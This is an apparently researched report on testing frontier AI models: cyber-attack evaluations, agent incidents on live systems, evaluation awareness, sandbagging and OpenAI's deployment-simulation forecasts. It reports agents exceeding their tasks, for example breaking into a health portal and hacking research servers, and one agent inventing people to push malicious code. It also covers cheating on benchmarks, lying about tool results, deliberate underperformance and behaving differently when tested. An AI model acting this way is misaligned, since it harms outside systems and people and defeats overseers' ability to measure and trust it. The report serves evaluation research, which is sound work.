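The choice of test can change which models look dangerous. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 0.52 on the nonpublic attack tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13. Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than recent frontier models at developing exploits and at attacking The Last Ones. The published scores don't show why the results differ. Safeguards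 may have held back some proprietary models in the nonpublic test, or the tools and tasks may have suited Kimi K3 better.

Heldt and colleagues also tested whether repairs lasted. In 92 of 524 cases (18%), at least one other tested attack still worked after a defending agent had stopped the original one. In a separate contest, attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which a defender had changed the code. But an attacker could read the repair and also won if it broke the program, so the contest does not show how often attackers defeat a sound repair.

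Irregular's 226 tasks on real software and hardware contain no planted flaws either. Some require the model to discover a new flaw and others to exploit a known one in a realistic setup. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the tasks that Irregular had predicted to be easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest. It did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the experts' predictions were an imperfect guide to how difficult the tasks were for the model.

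The model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and a modern phone. The browser flaw would not be enough for a real attack on its own, because Irregular had disabled the sandbox, a protective layer that an attacker would need a second flaw to get through.

Models can also find whole attack chains that nobody planned. A model that AISI tested on a staging copy of a real computing platform found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The route combined five steps and cost less than £150 in model use. AISI's engineers could follow it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

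### Errors in both directions

Leaked answers make tests too easy. He, Dong and colleagues cite a project that found 71 cases of memorised solutions in puzzle tests. After the project removed those cases, the success rate dropped by 29%. They conclude that capture-the-flag tests tend to overestimate capability in real attacks.

A model can also look for the answer during a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the task. AISI reads the records of its published evaluations by hand and knows of no case where undetected cheating raised a score, though it says its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

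Small token budgets make models look weaker. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrow tests, so that results stay comparable over time, and up to 100 million in its network simulations. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower with different amounts of computation. Each tenfold increase in computation brought a similar gain in performance, with no sign of levelling off. A failure at one budget is therefore weak evidence that the model would fail at ten times that budget.

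Faulty tasks and incomplete lists of flaws also hide ability. AISI accidentally gave models one impossible task. In Liu and colleagues' test, a score based only on the 110 listed flaws would leave out other real flaws that agents found, including a previously unknown one in the image-generation program ComfyUI.

Zero Energy probably overstates what the model could do in a real attack in some ways and understates it in others. The head start and the lack of a security team made success easier, but GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took only 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, and an attacker could spend much more. At that price, an attacker who doesn't care which company to break into could try 100 companies for about $5,000. Even if good defences reduced the success rate to 5%, about five attempts would succeed, which could still cause considerable harm.

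### Incidents on live systems

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website about Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The Australian government disclosed the breach in September, and the prime minister criticised OpenAI for its late notification.

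Two incidents in July happened during tests. Heldt and colleagues report that OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards were looking for the answers to a benchmark. The agents used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions, then broke into OpenAI's research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

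The other incident occurred at AISI, which had given agents internet access to match what a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

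Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such behaviour occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not reliable rates for either model, even under the same conditions, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. Some agents also reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind, and the runs are not independent if one makes misconduct easier in the next.

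Earlier tests had indicated that models were capable of such things. In April, two months before the Medicare breach, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own. GPT-5.5 later finished The Last Ones too, so the skill was not confined to one company's models. Many cases may not have required advanced skill. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

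The tests gave much less warning about propensity. AISI had directed Mythos Preview to attack, so its test showed what a model can do on request, but the Medicare agent's task was health research. To estimate how often an agent would break into a website during such work, testers would have had to give agents ordinary tasks with obstacles and count the break-ins. The nearest warning came from reports, more than a year old by then, of models cheating in evaluations, sometimes by attacking the evaluation systems. Those reports showed that a model might go beyond its task to reach a goal, but not how often it would do so on a public website.

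AISI did not anticipate how severe its own incident would be. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, misleading instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the task could be solved as intended.

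After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. These changes reduce the danger to outsiders but can make the tests less realistic, because nobody restricts a real attacker's internet access.

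Evidence from use also arrives slowly. In August, AISI wrote that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The Medicare breach had already happened, but the public did not learn of it until September. Martin reported in late September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That is some evidence against an immediate surge in attacks, but it predates the Zero Energy result, and some attacks may still be undiscovered or undisclosed.

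## When the model can tell that it is being tested

Structural splits let a developer hold out new combinations, sources and dates, but the model is still being tested. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, the developer learns only how it behaves under test conditions, not how it behaves in deployment.

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that its current input is a test. The term does not imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats the signs of a test as another input that can change behaviour. It describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While taking BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions were oddly specific, worked out which benchmark they might come from, found the answer key and used it.

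*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists formatting, such as multiple-choice options and stiff wording, and memories of well-known benchmarks as cues that a model can use to recognize a test. A tester can easily remove these cues by rewriting the questions and keeping them private, but the setting may still look artificial.

### Better conduct and hidden ability

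Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction:

| Kind of test | The model looks safer than it is | The model looks more dangerous than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | It behaves better because it expects someone to check | It behaves worse because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real |
| Dangerous capability | It underperforms on purpose | It looks up the answers instead of solving the task |

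If a model behaves better in a propensity test than in deployment, the test underestimates its rate of misconduct, and the developer may give the model too much access or too little supervision. Deliberate underperformance in a capability test, called sandbagging, can lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards its real abilities call for. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models now distinguish tests from deployment more often.

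Sandbagging is harder to fix than ordinary under-elicitation because a model that is holding back may keep doing so when given better prompts and tools. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged because losing its capabilities would have interfered with a long-term goal. But the goals in its instructions strongly affected its deceptive behaviour, so the tests don't show how often it would sandbag in ordinary use. Models can also misread a test. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, a model was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of samples.

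Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in deployment. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer will accept up to 10% in deployment. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in deployment.

A tester who mixes test-like and deployment-like scenarios has to report the misbehavior rate for each kind separately, because the average doesn't show whether the rates differ. In an equal mixture, a model that misbehaves in every test-like scenario and no others has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both kinds.

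### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Testers can make scenarios more realistic, but there is a limit to how far they can go. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* calls the obstacle the safe-to-dangerous shift. The argument has six steps:

1. Before release, a developer wants evidence that a model won't cause serious harm when it has the chance.
2. Nobody knows yet whether the model is safe, so the test must not give it a real chance to cause serious harm.
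3. A useful deployment gives the model some power to affect the world, and sometimes that includes the power to do serious harm.
4. The test and the most dangerous deployments therefore always differ in at least one way. Removing the difference would make the test itself dangerous.
5. A model might detect this difference, for example because a simulated service responds in ways that a real one would not.
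6. If the model would misbehave only when the danger is real, it could pass every safe test and still cause harm after release.

Attempts to measure the model's awareness have the same problem, because the developer would have to deploy the model to find out directly whether it can tell tests from deployment.

The model in step 6 doesn't even need to recognise tests. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* points out that it could behave well by default and misbehave only when confident that its situation was real. It would then need to recognise only some real situations.

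One reply is that models may not be able to tell tests from deployment reliably. *Bounding eval awareness* proposes checking this with trusted people in place of the model. They would explore two sets of environments, one resembling the tests and one with real access to coding tools, a computing cluster and the internet, and try to tell them apart. Testers would also fine-tune a classifier on records of these sessions, because language models can be better than people at inferring where a text came from. If both the people and the classifier failed, a model of roughly expert human ability would probably fail too. The classifier also needs a structural split, with whole kinds of test held out from its training, or it may learn only to recognize the tests the developer happened to build.

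This would be expensive, and it would not work for models far more capable than the people on the team. A model might also be better than they are at deciding where to look for clues. A commenter on the proposal also points out that the team could miss rare cases. Suppose the team examines 10,000 randomly chosen deployment situations and finds none that is unmistakably real. The true share could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 situations in a billion uses.

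Developers can also build tests from real past inputs, as OpenAI does when it regenerates replies to earlier conversations. The scenario is then real, but the tools' responses may still be simulated, and past conversations may not contain the opportunities to cause harm that a more capable model will have.

A model's activations can supplement the evidence from its behaviour. If they indicate that the model is treating a scenario as a test, its good conduct there is less reassuring. But checking that this method works in deployment requires data from deployment, so before release the developer has to rely on data from older models or limited internal use.

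Recognising a test makes the results misleading only if the model behaves differently as a result. Anthropic examined the activations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model seemed to regard a scenario as a test, didn't say so, and behaved well. In other cases, it seemed to think the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway, which is the opposite of hiding bad behaviour from testers. Anthropic chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so these cases don't show how common either pattern is.

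These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and found that none had high external validity. They think responsible research on the most dangerous properties may never reach that standard, which would limit the evidence but wouldn't show that the danger is absent.

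### How testers measure awareness

| Measure | Method | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | A person or another model searches the written reasoning for remarks about being tested | Awareness that the model doesn't write down |
| Direct questions | Testers show the model prompts or transcripts and ask which come from tests | Whether the model considers this when nobody asks, and whether it answers honestly |
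| Internal probes | A classifier looks for signs of awareness in the model's activations | Whether the information affects behaviour |

A model's stated reasoning is the easiest sign of test recognition to check, but a model can mention being tested less often while remaining just as able to recognise tests. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less than its predecessor did, according to a passage of Anthropic's system card that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

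Asking a model directly whether it is being tested measures its ability to tell. iMerit cites a study of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83 (guessing would give 0.5).

Internal probes work much like Fomin's classifier for malicious prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and found that they classified existing deception tests as test-like. Neither result shows that the models used this information, and a probe may respond to formatting that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

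Anthropic also uses a network that translates activations into ordinary language. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that this method found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in 16% of a test for destructive actions. The rate was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

### The latest rates

System cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, now often include figures for evaluation awareness. The OpenAI and Apollo figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figures for Anthropic's models come from the Mythos 5.2 card, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

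| Model | Setting | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Stated reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same coding tasks | Stated reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | Stated reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | Stated reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | Stated reasoning | 50.6% |
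| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal readouts | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal readouts | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal readouts | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal readouts | 43% |

The companies' figures can't be compared with each other because the tests and measures differ, but newer models generally have higher rates than older ones under similar conditions. The rate was 0.76% in the real coding traffic on which OpenAI based its simulation, though a mixture of models produced that traffic.

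Anthropic's measure is stricter. An investigator model reads each transcript with access to the internal readouts, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts link awareness to a specific choice. cheema points out that the card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic had described the effects on behaviour as modest.

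In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra recognised the test in half of its runs and never falsified labels in those, all 17 cases would come from the other 5,000 runs, a rate of 0.34%, which is still about a hundredth of Sol's. But if Astra recognised the test in 99% of runs, the 17 cases would come from just 100 runs, a rate of 17%. The rate at which Astra wrote that it was being tested can't rule this out, because it misses any awareness that the model didn't write down. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

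Awareness can also make a test unusable. Anthropic said it left out the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

Developers can't easily train away a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers removed training examples that mentioned being tested, but awareness still rose during training.

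### Changing the appearance of a test

The most direct way to measure the effect of awareness is to give a model the same task with and without signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that contained a planted opportunity to cheat. For one version, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

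| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If every test looked as obvious as the second version, Fable 5.2 would appear to cheat about a fifth as often as it does when nothing in the prompt mentions a test. But this result comes from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The extra line may also have acted as a reminder to behave well, and telling a model that it is being tested is not the same as letting it work that out. Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task where nobody had planted an opportunity to cheat, so its low cheating rate on recognisable traps may not hold in other work.

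Another experiment found the opposite effect, with models behaving better when prompts looked less like tests. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote 371 role-playing prompts to look more like real use while keeping the task the same, and used a probe to check that they had become less test-like. Across several models, honesty rose by 12.63%, deception fell by 25.49% and refusals rose by 12.82%. Another version of the paper reports effects in the same directions but about half as large (5.26%, 12.40% and 6.38%).

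The direction of the effect on the score may depend on the purpose the model infers for the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on potentially harmful requests. When the model treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. An overall awareness rate combines these two cases, although they have opposite effects on the score.

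Models' stated awareness of being tested may also predict these effects poorly. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* analysed 32,000 runs with six models and found that the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than the models' remarks about testing in their reasoning did.

Researchers can also change the model's reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo on a model trained not to scheme. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. Part of the apparent improvement from the training therefore depended on the model's awareness of being tested. The experiment doesn't show how the model would behave in deployment, which differs from a test in many other ways.

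A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also make its misconduct harder to interpret. The Astra card describes a simulation in which AISI gave Astra hard hacking tasks and internet access that seemed accidental. The model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of danger in real use. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their task.

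Testers can try to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic ran automated audits on ten models and found that both rewriting implausible scenarios and using a classifier to improve realism lowered the rate of awareness. Testers can also alter a model's activations. *Anton de la Fuente's Shortform* describes a study by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then altered its activations to make it act as if deployed, even when the prompt contained signs of a test. It is less clear how well this method works on awareness that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

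### Using fine-tuning to check for withheld ability

Reading transcripts is one way to look for sandbagging. Anthropic reviewed 800 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5.1's biological and cyber capabilities, and a grader model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is some reassurance, but OpenAI notes that a model's actions alone often can't show whether poor performance was intentional.

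Fine-tuning provides a different kind of evidence. If the model already has the ability, a little training on correct answers to similar tasks may be enough to bring it out. Fine-tuning can also correct ordinary under-elicitation.

Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of difficult biology questions, and a copy trained on 200 other questions scores 75%. So little training probably didn't teach the copy that much biology, but it may have taught the copy the expected answer format, so the jump does not prove sandbagging. Testers can apply the same training to a comparable model that they have no reason to suspect and see whether its score rises as much. The cause of the jump matters less for a decision about dangerous capabilities. The developer should plan around the 75%, since the model can reach that level with little extra training.

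Researchers have mostly tested methods for recovering hidden abilities on password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes earlier work in which prompting and fine-tuning recovered these abilities but altering the model's activations did not. It presents a way of altering activations that matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models. The method could be useful because fine-tuning requires correct answers and changes the model under test.

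*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also got good results from training, but warns that it may be easier to elicit capabilities from password-locked models than from models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Its experiment had ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often the check would fail. Internal probes are not a simple substitute, since *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites research in which probes generalised poorly from one kind of deception to another.

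A score that stays at 30% after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the training may have failed to bring it out. The second possibility is hardest to rule out on long, open-ended tasks, such as planning a research project, where testers may have no correct answers to train the model on and no reliable way to recognise a deliberately mediocre answer.

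## Forecasting behaviour from real conversations before release

A test is less likely to look artificial if its inputs come from real use. In a method called deployment simulation, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations and regenerates a reply in each with a model it has not yet released. The share of new replies in which the model misbehaves is a forecast of how often it will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

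### How the simulation works

1. **Sample past conversations.** OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The new model answers the message in conditions that resemble those of the real product. The simulation stops after this one reply.
3. **Look for new faults.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
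4. **Freeze the graders and forecast.** For each kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI fixes the instructions for a grading model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check after release.** The same graders label real conversations with the released model. The researchers then check whether they missed any kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

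Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The data exclude business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations.

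The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models answered them badly. These cover nine of the harmful-content categories. The other assumed each rate would match the previous model's.

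In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate of one of these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten and the prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

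Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of lying about tools. It did much worse on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, and it pointed to a fall when the rate tripled. Such misses are unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error across the releases of a factor of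 1.5.

The simulation did better than the assumption of unchanged rates on 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (P = 0.66). The score measured how improbable the outcome was under each forecast. The simulation's forecast was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

The figure of 8 out of 11 is less impressive than it looks, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly where rates change. Nobody knows before a release which rates those will be, so a developer has to start from the forecast. In the published figures, eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight had the direction right.

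The evidence that the simulation estimates GPT-5.4's rates better than challenging prompts do is also tentative. The simulation did better in six of nine categories (P = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in this period, so they could test the search for new faults on only one case. They found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so the result doesn't show that the audit would detect a rarer problem.

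### Changed conversations or an unfaithful simulation?

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed after the release, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions of the real product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in its own users' conversations.

Suppose the forecast, made with GPT-5.2's conversations, is 10 cases per 100,000. Repeating the simulation with GPT-5.4's conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 24. The first two figures come from the same model in the same simulated conditions, so the change in conversations accounts for the factor of 1.2 between them. The last two come from the same model and the same population of conversations, so the simulated conditions account for the remaining factor of 2. The total error is the product of these,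 a factor of 2.4. If one error had raised the forecast and the other had lowered it, they would have partly cancelled.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulated conditions. A perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging for the method because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next.

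Conversations change over time, however. The rate of a typical category varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during deployments, so users may not be the only cause of this variation. The researchers suggest sampling conversations from the most recent weeks.

OpenAI has since changed its method. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad replies about mental health than GPT-5.5, with no other significant changes. The significance threshold was 10%, without a correction for testing several categories, so one such change could easily be chance. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5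 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

According to the same card, OpenAI could not do the final check of fairly comparing its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates, because it had changed its pipeline too much. A developer that wants to learn from its forecasts has to keep the old measurement running until it has the real rates.

### Does the model recognise the simulation?

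Because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, Williams and colleagues looked for signs of recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways, using separate copies of the model as judges:

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulation | Tests for scheming | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
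| The reasoning considers how others oversee or grade the model | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

On all three measures, the simulation was far closer to real use than the scheming tests were. The judges mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Real conversations that they mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

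GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, so the previous replies were in its style. A new model that continues an older model's conversation might detect a difference in style, and these figures don't measure that.

### Why tools are hard to simulate

An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read or change files, websites and databases. OpenAI can't restore all of these to their earlier state. It also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems.

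Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses instead. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. The simulating model had four aids: the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. A version of GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real continuation of a task from a pair containing one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

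GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge in this test, so a stronger model might still notice a difference. The original record helps least when the new model does something the old one did not. If a new agent attacks a website that the old agent only read, the simulator has to invent what happens next. The attempt would still appear in the log, but anything the agent did afterwards would depend on what the simulator invented.

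OpenAI now uses such simulations to assess its agents. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But Astra still mentioned being tested far more often in simulated coding work than models did in the real traffic on which the simulation was based, so realistic inputs have not stopped agents from recognising tests.

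### Public conversations for outside testers

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. They regenerated the last reply in 100,000 conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

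In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling of the rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools. This is understandable, since about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

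Outside testers also can't see the private reasoning of most commercial models, and that reasoning helps a grader judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned conduct from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but errors for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Deployment simulation works best for faults that are common enough to turn up in the sample. If a fault occurs with probability p in each reply, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After a sample with no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n:

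| Replies without a single case | Upper bound on the rate | Possible cases a day in a service with 100 million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

A run of 100,000 clean conversations can't exclude a rate of 3 in 100,000. This upper bound assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the bound doubles. And if the fault is concentrated among a few users who each have many conversations, the replies aren't independent, and the sample contains less information than the same number of independent replies would.

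Finding an unknown kind of fault takes more data than checking for a known one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. After allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only rates above about 2.9 in 100,000. For one known fault in a sample of that size, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.4 in 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

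A message that gets a harmless reply once can also get a harmful one on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, choosing the most probable word at each step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but 74% produced at least one when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each.

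### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Developers can learn more from a sample with no failures by measuring, for each query, the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

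If p is a query's elicitation probability, its score is

ψ = −log(−log p)

The method takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one. Extending the line gives the score that, for example, one query in a million would exceed.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase:

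| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
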